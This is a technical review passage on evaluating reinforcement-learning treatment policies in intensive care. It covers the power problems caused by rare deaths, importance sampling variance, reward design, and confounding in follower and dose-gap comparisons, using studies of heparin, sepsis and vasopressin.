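An evaluation that judges each episode only by survival or death can have too little information because few patients die, because few episodes match the learned policy, or because each episode provides only one outcome for a long series of decisions. Each of these problems can occur without the others.

Rare deaths make evaluation difficult even when there is only one decision to evaluate. Hatamyar and Kreif (2023), in *Policy Learning with Rare Outcomes*, studied rules for allocating subsidised health insurance in Indonesia to reduce infant mortality. When an outcome is this rare, most records contribute little information, and estimates of the effect vary widely from one sample to the next. Rules learned from doubly robust scores also did worse than rules learned from estimates of each person's benefit.

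The other two problems can occur even when deaths are common. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, studied 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, 21% of whom died. Possible values ran from −100 to +100, but their unweighted importance sampling estimates varied over a range many orders of magnitude wider. They give two reasons for this. A patient could have up to 20 treatment decisions but only one outcome, and very few patients had received the learned policy's treatment at every step.

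### How many deaths a comparison needs

Liu and colleagues report a mortality of 1.83% under clinicians' actual treatments and 0.74% for their best heparin policy. Leaving aside how they obtained the second figure, one can ask how many patients a fair comparison, such as a randomised trial, would need to tell two such rates apart. The usual formula for the number of patients in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

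where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two mortality rates. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from requiring 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For the heparin figures, this gives 7.85 × (0.0180 + 0.0073) / 0.0109², or about 1,670 patients per group.

| Fall in mortality | Relative fall | Patients per group | Expected deaths, both groups |
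|---|---|---|---|
| 1.83% to 0.74% | 60% | 1,670 | 43 |
| 20% to 8.1% | 60% | 130 | 36 |
| 1.83% to 1.46% | 20% | 19,000 | 625 |
| 20% to 16% | 20% | 1,440 | 520 |

Detecting the same relative fall in mortality takes about 13 times as many patients in the low-mortality comparison, but the number of deaths is similar. If the 1,884 patients in the heparin study's external test set were a trial with two equal groups, it would have only about a 56% chance of detecting a fall from 1.83% to 0.74%. That 60% relative fall would be extraordinary for a change in dosing. A 20% fall is more plausible, but detecting it would take 38,000 patients in total, more than six times as many as the whole heparin study had.

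It would be wrong to conclude that rare deaths make every estimate less precise. In absolute terms, precision improves. Among 1,000 patients, the standard error of a mortality rate is 1.3 percentage points when the rate is 20% and only 0.4 points when it is 2%. The standard error as a share of the rate behaves differently:

$$\frac{\mathrm{SE}(\hat p)}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

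Here $k = np$ is the expected number of deaths. The relative standard error is about 6% with 200 deaths and 22% with 20. With a dataset at 2% mortality, evaluators can therefore rule out a policy that would add five deaths per 100 patients, but they may be unable to tell whether a policy would halve deaths.

### Rare deaths among matching episodes

These calculations assume that every patient counts fully, but in importance sampling most do not. In the earlier ten-step example with 60% agreement, only about six episodes in 1,000 match the policy throughout. At 2% mortality, we would expect 0.12 deaths among those six.

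There is an 89% chance that none of the six patients died, in which case the estimated mortality under the policy is zero. If the weights are equal, one death raises the estimate to 17%, so no possible estimate is close to 2%. Researchers would need 1,000 matching episodes, and therefore about 165,000 records, to expect 20 deaths.

Sun and Tang had more deaths, 1,089 in 18,377 stays (5.9%). But their effective sample size was 162 with four-hour steps, equivalent to only about ten deaths, and 48 with one-hour steps, equivalent to about three. Their interval for the four-hour policy's survival rate corresponds to a mortality between 3.3% and 7.5%.

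Patients who die may also be less likely to match, because their episodes tend to be longer. In the same data, patients who died spent an average of 61.4 hours in intensive care and survivors 45.7, a difference of about four steps. At 60% agreement, the chance of matching at four further steps is 13%. Importance sampling compensates by giving larger weights to the longer episodes that do match, so a single death among them can change the estimate substantially.

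### When nobody dies

In the limiting case, every patient in the records survives. With an undiscounted terminal reward of 100 for survival, every return is 100, and weighted importance sampling gives

$$\hat V_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i \times 100}{\sum_i w_i} = 100$$

for any policy that matches at least one episode. A careful policy and a reckless one get the same score. Ordinary importance sampling gives 100 times the average weight, which does vary between policies, but only because of chance, poor overlap or errors in the estimated behaviour policy. Fitted Q evaluation also has nothing to distinguish treatments by, since each of them led to a reward of 100. If the researchers discount the reward, policies can differ again, but only through the length of the stays that match them.

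A treatment can carry a risk of death even if no patient in the records died. If none of 300 patients died, the upper 95% confidence limit for mortality is about 1% (3 divided by the number of patients). That limit applies only to the treatments those patients received, and a new policy could be more dangerous.

A learning algorithm may still produce a reasonable policy from such data. Li, Misra and colleagues found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that offline methods often learned safe and effective policies on benchmark datasets even when every reward was zero. This might happen with methods such as BCQ and CQL because they favour the recorded treatments, which may already be good. So a policy may look sensible to clinicians even if the algorithm learned nothing from patients' outcomes.

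If no patients die, an evaluation that sorts clinicians' episodes by survival also fails, because the "bad" group is empty, leaving nothing to compare with the "good" group. Liu and colleagues give this as one reason for splitting episodes by their count of stepwise improvements instead. Their other reason is that a patient's final outcome is a poor guide to the quality of individual decisions.

The study's own data did include deaths, so its practical problem is that the "bad" group is small. The study set aside 20% of the 4,012 abdominal surgery patients, about 800 people, for validation. If each patient were one episode, a mortality of 1.83% would put only about 15 episodes in the "bad" group, and any average over that group would depend heavily on those few patients.

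### Cutting long stays into segments

Dividing long stays into shorter episodes lowers the death rate per episode, because only a patient's last episode can end in death. Suppose 100 patients each stay for 60 four-hour steps, and 12 of them die. If each stay is one episode, mortality is 12% per episode. If researchers split each stay into six episodes, the same 12 deaths are spread over 600 episodes, and mortality per episode falls to 2%.

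The dataset now looks six times as large, but it still contains only 12 deaths. Segments from one patient also tend to resemble each other, so a statistical test that treats all 600 as independent will overstate the certainty of the result.

Segmenting also affects what counts as success. The 12 patients who died contribute 60 earlier segments that end with the patient alive. If segments were sorted by survival, these 60 would count as good and make up about a tenth of the good segments. If a dose in the third segment began the decline that killed a patient in the sixth, the death would not count against that dose.

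Shorter episodes still have an advantage, because the variance of importance sampling grows exponentially with the number of decisions, as *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) explains. But evaluating segments can only estimate what would happen if the policy took over for 40 hours, starting from whatever condition clinicians' earlier treatment had left the patient in. The 2022 paper instead suggests keeping the episode whole and reducing the variance by leaving states judged negligible out of the weights.

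Liu and colleagues judge policies using a mortality of 1.83%. In their table of patient characteristics, however, 90-day mortality is 22.5% for MIMIC-IV and 14.7% for eICU, a total of 399 deaths, or about 16% of patients. They split "extremely long" records into segments, which may explain part of the gap, but they don't report the length or number of the segments. If splitting were the only cause, each patient would have contributed about nine segments on average.

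Other factors could explain the gap. Many patients may have died after their recorded treatment ended, and the researchers discarded time windows with missing data. The two mortality figures may not refer to the same patients, because the percentages in the table imply groups of about 560 and 1,870 patients, which match neither the abdominal nor the non-abdominal group described in the text. Until the gap is explained, 1.83% is best read as deaths per evaluated episode, and a fall to 0.74% can't be taken as a forecast of how many patients would live.

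### One outcome for many decisions

Even when many patients die, a terminal reward provides little information about individual treatments. If a patient receives 13 helpful doses and one harmful one and survives, all 14 belong to a successful episode. To identify the harmful dose, an algorithm needs data from many similar patients who were treated differently at that point. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

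If the fall in mortality from 1.83% to 0.74% came in equal parts from 14 decisions, each decision would have lowered mortality by about 0.08 percentage points. By the power formula, detecting the effect of one of these decisions from deaths alone would take about 455,000 patients per group.

The more time passes between treatment and outcome, the more other causes can affect the outcome. *medR* (2026), a study of reward design for intensive care, argues that a policy should be rewarded or penalised only for outcomes it can control. Penalising a death 60 days after discharge may teach the algorithm that stabilising and discharging patients is a mistake. This objection applies to rewards based on 90-day survival, such as the AI Clinician's. But, as Komorowski and colleagues argue, better measurements in hospital don't guarantee longer survival.

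Rewards given only at the end can also differ in ways that matter. Some researchers reward survival and penalise death equally, while others only penalise death, as Nanayakkara (2022) notes in a workshop paper. Sun and Tang reward survival and leave death at zero, and for this choice they cite *Between life and death: Examining sparse reward designs in healthcare RL*, a 2025 workshop paper by Shi, Lafrance and Tang. "Sparse" means that most steps have no reward.

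Without discounting, these versions rank policies identically in weighted importance sampling, because each return is a simple rescaling of survival. Discounting removes this equivalence because later outcomes count less. Under a penalty for death, delaying a death then improves the score, while under a reward for survival, an early discharge scores better than a late one.

When deaths are rare, the effect of timing can swamp the effect of survival. Gottesman and colleagues offer an approximation for a policy's value when survival earns 100 and death −100:

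$$V \approx \gamma^{\bar T}\,\big[100(1-m) - 100m\big]$$

Here $m$ is mortality and $\bar T$ is the average number of steps. With their $\gamma$ of 0.95 and average of 13 steps, a mortality of 21% gives a value of about 30, which agrees with their estimate for clinicians. At the mortality rates of the heparin study, the formula gives 49.5 for 1.83% and 50.6 for 0.74%, so preventing 60% of deaths adds 1.1. Ending the average episode one four-hour step sooner, with no change in mortality, would add 2.6, so a policy could gain more from discharging patients earlier than from preventing deaths.

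### What stepwise rewards add

A reward at every step gives far more data. If 1,884 patients have ten steps each, there are 18,840 changes in the SOFA score to learn from, compared with about 34 deaths at a mortality of 1.83%. A simple comparison may also need fewer patients. If the total fall in SOFA had a standard deviation of 3 points between patients, detecting a difference of half a point would take about 565 patients per group, even if nobody died.

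Stepwise rewards also make better use of episodes that match the policy only at first. In per-decision importance sampling, each reward has a weight based only on the treatments up to that point:

$$\hat V_{\text{PDIS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_t \gamma^t\, w_{i,t}\, r_{i,t}$$

If the learned policy and the clinicians agree 60% of the time at each step, then of 1,000 episodes, 600 still match after the first step, 360 after the second, 78 after the fifth and 6 after the tenth. All 600 can contribute to the estimate of the first reward. With a terminal reward, the formula loses this advantage because every earlier reward is zero, and only the six episodes that match through the tenth step contribute. Later stepwise rewards remain just as hard to estimate, so the method is most informative about the start of treatment.

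With SOFA rewards, the evaluation estimates how much organ function would improve instead of whether more patients would survive. Any conclusion about survival then depends on how well SOFA can stand in for death.

A penalty for death makes the average return depend on survival, but only slightly when deaths are rare. With Liu and colleagues' reward of −15 for the step before a death, a fall in mortality from 1.83% to 0.74% would raise the average return by about 0.16 points (0.0109 × 15), ignoring discounting and the SOFA change that the penalty replaces. A policy that prevented no deaths could achieve the same increase by lowering patients' final SOFA scores by an average of 0.16 points.

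The size of the penalty also determines how large a change in organ failure counts as much as one death. In Liu and colleagues' reward, it is 15 SOFA points. A patient whose score fell from 18 to 2 and who then suddenly died would have a return of +1, higher than the zero of a survivor whose score never changed. Such a case would be very unusual, but it could not happen with Wu and colleagues' reward, because the difference between survival and death there equals 48/0.6 = 80 SOFA points, and the whole scale has only 24.

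Such choices affect the results. *Position* (2024), a critical review of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, found that changing the reward could produce quite different performance even when the evaluation method stayed the same. It also found that the learned policies sometimes did worse than simple baselines, including random ones. *medR* adds that a reward suited to one group of patients may not suit another, even within the same database.

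More frequent rewards can also make a biased result look more certain. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, the study of stroke patients, FQE at first gave the learned policy a small, barely significant advantage of 0.0069 over doctors (p = 0.048). When the researcher added a penalty for patients who deteriorated within 72 hours, the advantage rose to 0.0101 and appeared highly significant (p = 0.0002).

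The researcher then used a model to predict both parts of the reward from the patient's condition before treatment, and subtracted those predictions. The advantage fell to 0.0025, which is compatible with no effect (p = 0.29). Most of the bias came from the final outcome, and adjusting that part alone eliminated the gain. The early penalty had strengthened the evidence for an improvement that largely reflected how ill the patients were to begin with.

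Some researchers use frequent measurements to give the algorithm more to learn from, while keeping survival as the goal. *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* (2023) uses both mortality and frequently measured biomarkers to rule out treatments, then trains the final policy on mortality alone. *Empowering Clinicians with Medical Decision Transformers* (Abdul Rahman, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to predict clinicians' doses from the patient's history, the eventual outcome and the severity score at the next step. To get a recommendation, a clinician enters survival as the desired outcome and specifies a short-term improvement in the score. Neither method adds deaths to the records, so the small number of deaths still limits any evaluation of whether the resulting policy saves lives.

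## Do patients whose treatment matched the policy show that it works?

Some researchers find patients whose recorded treatment matched the learned policy most of the time, call them followers, and compare their outcomes with those of other patients. This comparison is simple, but confounding can bias it because nobody assigned the followers to the policy.

### From diabetes to heparin

The method used in the heparin work came from a study of diabetes. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal treatment recommendations for diabetes patients using the Markov decision process*, used South Korean health insurance records to learn a policy for prescribing one, two or three drugs. They divided patients into 72 states by complications, risk score, years since diagnosis and blood sugar. They counted a patient as a follower of the policy if the prescriptions matched it for more than 50% of the patient's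 record.

Complications came 0.93 years later in male followers than in other men, and 0.88 years later in female followers than in other women. Oh and colleagues write that they "proved" their recommendations can delay complications. Their tiny p-values make chance an unlikely explanation, but a t-test doesn't show whether the drugs caused the difference. The groups had similar average age, weight, cholesterol and blood sugar, and the researchers adjusted for nothing else.

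The complications may also have influenced who became a follower. The policy recommended a single drug in 78% of the states for men without complications, and more often recommended two drugs once complications appeared. A man who developed a complication early and stayed on one drug could therefore stop matching the policy for the rest of his record, and so count as a non-follower because of his complication.

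Liu and colleagues applied the same comparison to heparin. They tried matching thresholds from 50% to 90% of the record and reported results for episodes that matched the policy on more than 70%. The table shows the results for policies trained with the original SOFA score and with their smoothed version of it. Across all episodes, mortality was 1.83% and the average hospital stay was 11.11 days.

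| Algorithm | Followers' mortality, original SOFA | Followers' mortality, smoothed SOFA | Followers' stay in days, original SOFA | Followers' stay in days, smoothed SOFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1.35% | – | 10.45 | – |
| DQN | 1.37% | 1.13% | 10.18 | 8.08 |
| Double DQN | 1.26% | 1.07% | 8.02 | 9.85 |
| BCQ | 1.26% | 0.94% | 10.89 | 10.55 |
| CQL | 1.17% | 0.74% | 9.92 | 9.42 |

These figures are the observed outcomes of patients whose clinicians happened to give doses similar to those a policy recommended. No patient received heparin because a policy recommended it, and the figures don't show what would have happened if the other patients had received the recommended doses. The abstract nevertheless presents them as reductions that the policies achieved, with the best one "reducing mortality from 1.83% to 0.74%".

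All nine policies look better than current practice. They may all be good, but the same pattern would also appear if patients whose treatment matched almost any policy tended to be healthier. The best policy also depends on which outcome is used. Double DQN with the original score has the shortest stay, but five other policies have lower mortality.

The follower comparison is like importance sampling with very crude weights, where every episode above the threshold gets 1 and the rest get 0. It doesn't correct for how likely clinicians were to give the matching treatments. A follower's treatment can also differ from the policy at up to 30% of steps. In a 20-step episode, five doses could differ from the policy's, and any of them might have mattered more than the 15 that matched.

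### How few deaths may lie behind 0.74%

Liu and colleagues don't report how many patients received treatment that matched each policy, or how many of those patients died. If, for example, 3 of 405 matching episodes ended in death, mortality would be 0.74%, with a 95% interval from about 0.15% to 2.2%. That interval includes the overall rate of 1.83%. One more death would raise the estimate to 0.99%.

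The conclusion depends heavily on the missing count. One death in 135 episodes also gives a death rate of 0.74%, with an interval from 0.02% to 4.1%. Ten deaths in 1,351 episodes would give the same rate with an interval from 0.35% to 1.4%, and chance alone would then be a poor explanation for the difference.

Comparing several policies makes it more likely that one will show low mortality by chance. If true mortality were 1.83% in a group of 405, there would be about a 6% chance of three or fewer deaths. With nine separate groups of that size, the chance that at least one would have so few deaths is about 44%. The real groups probably share many episodes, so the chance would be lower, but still above 6%.

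The published significance tests don't settle whether the policy works. Liu and colleagues report that, for DQN, the smoothed score lowered mortality from 1.37% to 1.13% (p = 0.0489). An ordinary comparison of two separate groups would need about 16,600 episodes per group to reach that p-value, but the whole study had only 5,896 patients. Either long records were split into many segments, or the test compared something other than individual deaths, such as averages over repeated training runs. Both would be weaker evidence than a test on thousands of separate patients.

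### Who becomes a follower

How sick patients are affects whether their treatment matches the policy. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021), the learned fluid policy was closer to no treatment than to clinicians' practice, because it avoided large volumes in patients without shock. Patients whose treatment matches such a policy have often received little fluid, and clinicians tend to give little fluid to patients who seem to need little.

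Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, found that clinicians commonly gave the sickest patients the highest doses of fluid and vasopressors, while the learned policies rarely recommended those doses. The sickest patients whose treatment matched a policy would therefore tend to be those who managed on less. But for patients with SOFA scores below 5, the policies were five to seven times as likely as clinicians to give vasopressors. A mildly ill patient whose treatment matched might be someone whose doctor had a particular reason for concern. Selection by severity can therefore make a policy look better or worse than it is. The heparin paper doesn't report starting SOFA scores separately for patients whose treatment matched its policy and those whose treatment didn't, so readers can't tell whether selection made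 the policy look better or worse.

Patients whose treatment matched the policy can also be healthier simply because the policy recommends the most common dose. Suppose that 100 patients have the same SOFA score. Clinicians give 90 of them the usual dose of heparin, and 1% of these patients die. They withhold it from the other 10 because of bleeding, and 10% of those die. Overall mortality is 1.9%. If the policy recommends the usual dose for everyone, the patients whose treatment matched it have a mortality of 1%, which looks like a large improvement. But the policy only recommends what clinicians already do for most patients, and it would also give heparin to the 10 who are bleeding.

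In the diabetes study, the policy recommended doctors' most frequent prescription in 49 of 72 states for men (68%) and 44 of 72 for women (61%). Oh and colleagues present this agreement as evidence that the recommendations are acceptable. It also means that many patients whose treatment differed from the policy's recommendation were not given their doctors' usual choice, perhaps because the usual drugs had failed or were unsuitable.

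Episode length also affects which patients match a policy. Gottesman and colleagues found that 25 of 3,855 test patients with sepsis received treatment that matched a learned policy at every step. These 25 patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. When the policy always chose clinicians' most common treatment, 167 patients matched, but their average stay was still only 6 intervals.

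A 70% threshold is less strict, but the chance of meeting it still depends on the episode's length. The table shows the chance that an episode matches on more than 70% of its steps if each step matches independently with the same probability.

| Steps in episode | 60% agreement per step | 80% agreement per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 74% |
| 20 | 13% | 80% |
| 40 | 7% | 91% |

In a long episode, the share of matching steps tends to be close to the average. When average agreement is below the threshold, long episodes rarely qualify, so short ones make up more of the follower group. When it is above the threshold, long episodes usually qualify.

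This effect alone can produce shorter stays and lower mortality among followers. In a hypothetical dataset, 1,000 episodes have 5 steps and 1% mortality, and another 1,000 have 20 steps and 3% mortality. Heparin has no effect, and the chance of agreement with the policy is 60% at every step. About 337 short episodes and 126 long ones qualify as followers. Their average length is 9.1 steps, against 12.5 for all episodes, and their mortality is 1.5%, against 2%. A study could wrongly report that the policy shortened stays by 27% and cut mortality by almost a quarter.

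### Mortality and the dose gap

A related method plots mortality against the gap between the dose a policy recommended and the dose the patient received. Raghu and colleagues calculated this gap at every time step, then worked out in-hospital mortality for each size of gap. With vasopressors, mortality was lowest when the gap was zero and rose as the gap widened, which they took as "indicating the validity of the learned policy". With fluids, mortality fell as the gap widened for one of their models, and they concluded that this model had learned a weaker policy.

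These plots contain less information than the number of time steps suggests. If a patient dies after 20 steps, the same death counts 20 times, once at each step's gap. Long stays therefore have more influence than short ones.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017), a second paper from Raghu's group, has separate plots for patients with low, medium and high SOFA scores. Among patients with medium scores, mortality was low when the doses they received matched the policy's, but the results were weaker for the sickest patients. The group suggests there may have been too little data for these patients and advises caution about relying on the policy for them.

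Gottesman and colleagues tested the method by plotting two obviously bad policies the same way, one that chose treatments at random and one that never gave any treatment. Both produced a U-shaped curve like the learned policy's, with the lowest mortality at a gap of zero. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

The explanation lies in how researchers divide doses into bands. The gap is

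$$\text{gap} = \text{dose given} - \text{dose recommended}$$

If a policy recommends no treatment, the gap between the recommended and actual dose is the dose the patient received. Sicker patients tend to receive higher doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the gap even if the drug has no effect.

Other policies produce nearly the same plot because most of the dose bands are close to zero on the scale of the graph. Suppose a patient received 1,500 mL of fluid in four hours. The gap is 1,500 mL for a policy of no treatment, 1,475 mL for one that recommends 25 mL, and 1,385 mL for one that recommends 115 mL. These recommendations fall in three different bands, but their points almost coincide. Only recommendations in the highest band move a point far.

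Bands of equal width would reduce this problem, but nearly all patients would fall into the lowest few bands, leaving little data on the sickest. Gottesman and colleagues advise against such plots and recommend asking clinicians whether the policy makes sense, but researchers still use the plots. *Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) plots dose gaps separately by SOFA severity and treats a V-shaped curve as the sign of a good policy. Separating patients by severity helps, but clinicians still give higher doses to the sicker patients within each SOFA band. The V-shape is weak evidence for the learned policy unless random and no-treatment policies produce clearly different curves.

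### A stronger comparison with vasopressin

The best case for comparing matching and non-matching treatment comes from a study of when to add vasopressin, a second drug to raise blood pressure, in septic shock. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a policy from 3,608 patients in California and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. More than 4,100 of the test patients died, so deaths were not scarce. The policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of the test patients, while clinicians started it in 31%.

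The researchers judged agreement hour by hour instead of labelling whole stays. They also used inverse probability weighting, which gives each patient a weight of

$$w = \frac{1}{P(\text{treatment received} \mid \text{patient's condition})}$$

Suppose, for example, that 80 of 100 mildly ill patients and 20 of 100 severely ill patients match a policy, and that mortality is 5% for the mildly ill and 40% for the severely ill, whatever the treatment. Among the 100 matching patients, 4 + 8 = 12 die, compared with 1 + 32 = 33 of the 100 others. With weighting, each mildly ill matching patient counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients, and each severely ill one as 1/0.2 = 5. The matching group then represents 100 mildly ill and 100 severely ill patients, with a mortality of 22.5%. The same calculation gives 22.5% for the others, so the policy no longer appears to reduce mortality.

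After this adjustment, matching the vasopressin policy was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). The researchers applied the same analysis to three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose passed 0.7 µg/kg/min, and found that matching these rules was associated with higher odds of death. This helps answer the objection that any policy would look good, although the result depends on which rules are chosen. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, argue that the rules started vasopressin too late to represent good current practice, and suggest a norepinephrine threshold of 0.25 µg/kg/min instead.

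Weighting can only correct for differences between patients that were recorded. Murray and colleagues point out that the data lacked important information about antibiotics and whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. A hospital that handles both well might also start vasopressin early, and its patients would then do better for reasons unrelated to vasopressin.

Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be by calculating an E-value:

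$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

Here $RR$ is the risk ratio, inverted if it is below 1. The square root of the odds ratio gives an approximate risk ratio of 0.9, or 1.11 when inverted, so the E-value is 1.46. A hidden factor that raised both the chance of matching and the chance of survival, each by a ratio of 1.46, could explain the whole result. For the weaker end of the odds ratio's interval, 0.91, the E-value is only 1.27, so a hidden factor of that strength could make the result compatible with no benefit.

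The researchers also looked for associations that should not exist, such as one between matching the policy and dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour. None was statistically significant. But the odds ratio for the odd-versus-even test was 1.17, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.44, so that test could have missed a bias about as large as the reported benefit.

The main result also weakened under other reasonable choices. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11). The association was not significant with two-hour steps or with equal weights for the parts of the reward. Murray and colleagues add that the benefit is larger than would be expected from randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs. In a pooled analysis of those trials, the risk ratio for death was 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). However, the trials did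 not test this policy's timing, so it could still have a larger benefit.

A randomised trial avoids the problem that patients whose treatment matched the policy may differ from those whose treatment didn't. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes such a trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital switches between norepinephrine thresholds of 0.1 and 0.4 µg/kg/min for starting vasopressin, and the main outcome is death within 28 days. Clinicians may depart from the assigned threshold, but this doesn't change which group a patient belongs to if researchers compare patients by assignment. The trial tests fixed thresholds instead of the learned policy, so it can show whether earlier vasopressin helps but not whether the policy picks the right moment for each patient.

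### Improving the heparin comparison

The heparin study could adopt much of the vasopressin study's approach without new data. The simplest improvement would be to report the number of followers, non-followers and deaths for every policy and threshold, along with each group's starting SOFA scores and lengths of stay. Intervals should account for several segments coming from the same patient.

Researchers could also classify patients early, before most outcomes occur. *Comparing high-flow nasal cannula and non-invasive ventilation in critical care*, a study of breathing support, labelled patients by whether their first treatment matched the one a model recommended, and kept that label even if they later switched treatments. For heparin, researchers could classify patients by their agreement with the policy over the first 24 hours, include only those still in hospital at that point, and count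 deaths from then on. Every patient would have the same number of steps in which to match, and later complications could not change the groups. Researchers would still need to adjust for severity at the start, for example by inverse probability weighting.

Reporting mortality for patients whose treatment matched comparison policies, such as no heparin, random doses or the most common dose, would be just as informative. If mortality in these groups was also near 0.74%, the learned policy's result would be little evidence that it works. The case for testing the learned policy would be stronger if patients who matched it still had lower mortality after adjustment. Even then, a reliable comparison would need about 1,670 patients per group.

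## How are clinicians' episodes sorted into good and bad?

The heparin researchers also reverse the follower comparison. They sort clinicians' episodes by how well they went, then measure how closely the learned policy agrees with the treatment in each group. They rate a policy higher when it agrees with the treatment in good episodes and differs from the treatment in bad ones. The result depends on how they separate good episodes from bad, which they have done in two ways.

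### Sorting by survival

In their 2024 heparin study, Liu and colleagues called an episode good if the patient survived and bad if the patient died. They had trained several algorithms on MIMIC-IV records of patients with sepsis after abdominal surgery, and the algorithms gave different values to the same treatments. To decide which algorithm to trust, they compared the policies with the good and bad episodes. The most reliable algorithm was TD(0), which updates the value of each state from the value of the next state.

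The table shows how often the TD(0) policy agreed with clinicians in each group. The researchers measured agreement by relative gain and by the action similarity rate, which compares treatments directly.

| Data | Measure | Agreement with good episodes | Agreement with bad episodes | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | Action similarity | 64.6% | 44.1% | 20.5 |
| MIMIC-IV | Relative gain | 73.2% | 35.8% | 37.4 |
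| eICU | Action similarity | 61.5% | 45.2% | 16.3 |
| eICU | Relative gain | 69.1% | 38.3% | 30.8 |

Most of the gap remained in eICU, whose patients came from other hospitals. But for the same policy and patients, the gap is nearly twice as large when measured by relative gain as when measured by action similarity, so a gap of 20 points means little unless it is compared with another gap on the same measure.

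Liu and colleagues (2025) credit the survival-based split to Oh and colleagues, whose diabetes study contains a follower comparison but no such split.

Labeling an episode by whether the patient survived gives every treatment in it the same label. Perera and colleagues object to this labeling in earlier methods that learned by imitating clinicians. If two patients in the same state receive the same dose of heparin and only one survives, that dose is labeled good in one episode and bad in the other.

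### Sorting by steps

The 2025 paper replaces survival with a count of improvements. Researchers first label each step good or bad according to whether the SOFA score fell. They then calculate the share of good steps in the episode,

$$\rho = \frac{N_g}{n}$$

where $N_g$ is the number of good steps and $n$ is the length of the episode. The episode is good if $\rho$ is at least as high as a threshold $\tau$, and bad otherwise. For example, a patient with scores of 9, 8, 7, 8 and 6 improved in three of four steps. The share is 75%, so the episode is good at a threshold of 0.7 and bad at 0.8.

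Liu and colleagues examined thresholds from 0.5 to 1 and reported detailed results for 0.7. They also use $\tau$ for the share of matching steps needed to count a patient as a follower. This is a separate use of the symbol, because whether an episode is good depends only on the patient's scores, not on the policy.

### The continuous score

The original SOFA score registers a change only when a measurement crosses a cut-off. For platelets (in thousands per mm³), the cut-offs include 150, 100 and 50, as *Compositionality in Time Series* (2025) lists them. Liu and colleagues' smoothed version, called cxSOFA, replaces each component's steps with a curve. For a platelet count $x$, the curve is

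$$f(x) = \max\left(0,\; -1.367\times10^{-6}x^3 + 4.075\times10^{-4}x^2 - 0.0573x + 4\right)$$

| Platelet count | Original score | cxSOFA |
|---|---|---|
| 149 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 102 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 99 | 2 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.98 |
| 49 | 3 | 2.01 |

A fall from 149 to 102 now adds 0.94 points instead of none, and a fall from 102 to 99 adds 0.05 instead of 1. The curve also gives lower scores overall. A count of 99 scores 2 points on the original scale but about 1 on the curve.

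Smoothing the score can turn a bad step into a good one. Suppose a patient's platelets drop from 101 to 99 while the ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen breathed in improves from 210 to 290. The original score rises by a point because the platelets cross a cut-off while the oxygen ratio stays within one band. In cxSOFA, the lung component is 4 minus the ratio divided by 100, so it falls from 1.9 to 1.1. The clotting component rises by only 0.03, so the total falls by about 0.77 and the step counts as good.

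Any dose of dobutamine, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat, puts the circulation component at 2 points or more, so starting or stopping the drug can still change the score abruptly.

Like Liu and colleagues, *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) smooths SOFA. Its patient simulator, MedGym, keeps the cut-offs but rounds off each one with an S-shaped curve. MedGym's score leaves out platelets because too many values were missing. It would therefore be a poor choice for studying heparin, since platelets are SOFA's measure of clotting.

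### Unchanged scores

The 2025 paper gives two different rules for a step in which the score stays the same. In the text, a step is good only if its reward is above 0, meaning that the score fell, but in the equation for $N_g$, a reward of 0 also counts as good.

Take a patient whose SOFA scores are 8, 8, 7, 7, 7, 8, 7 and 7. These eight scores give seven steps:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
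|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score | 8 to 8 | 8 to 7 | 7 to 7 | 7 to 7 | 7 to 8 | 8 to 7 | 7 to 7 |
| Reward | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Two of the seven steps (29%) are good under the text's rule, and six (86%) are good under the equation. With a threshold of 0.7, the episode is therefore bad under the text's rule and good under the equation.

The rule in the text is impractical with whole-number scores. In a stay of 20 steps, the score would have to fall at least 14 times, by at least one point each time. A patient who starts at 10 could meet that requirement only if the score also rose by at least four points in total during the stay. A patient who recovered steadily from 10 to 0 and stayed there would have at most 10 good steps, so the episode would count as bad. The equation is more workable and is probably the rule that Liu and colleagues applied.

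The equation has the opposite fault, because a patient whose score remains at 15 for the whole stay has 100% good steps despite severe organ failure.

Exact ties are much rarer with cxSOFA, so the difference between the two rules matters less, but small fluctuations now decide the labels. If a stable patient's smoothed score varies at random around one level, it has about a 6% chance of falling in at least seven of ten steps. That patient's episode will almost always be labeled bad under cxSOFA, though it could be entirely good under the original score and the equation.

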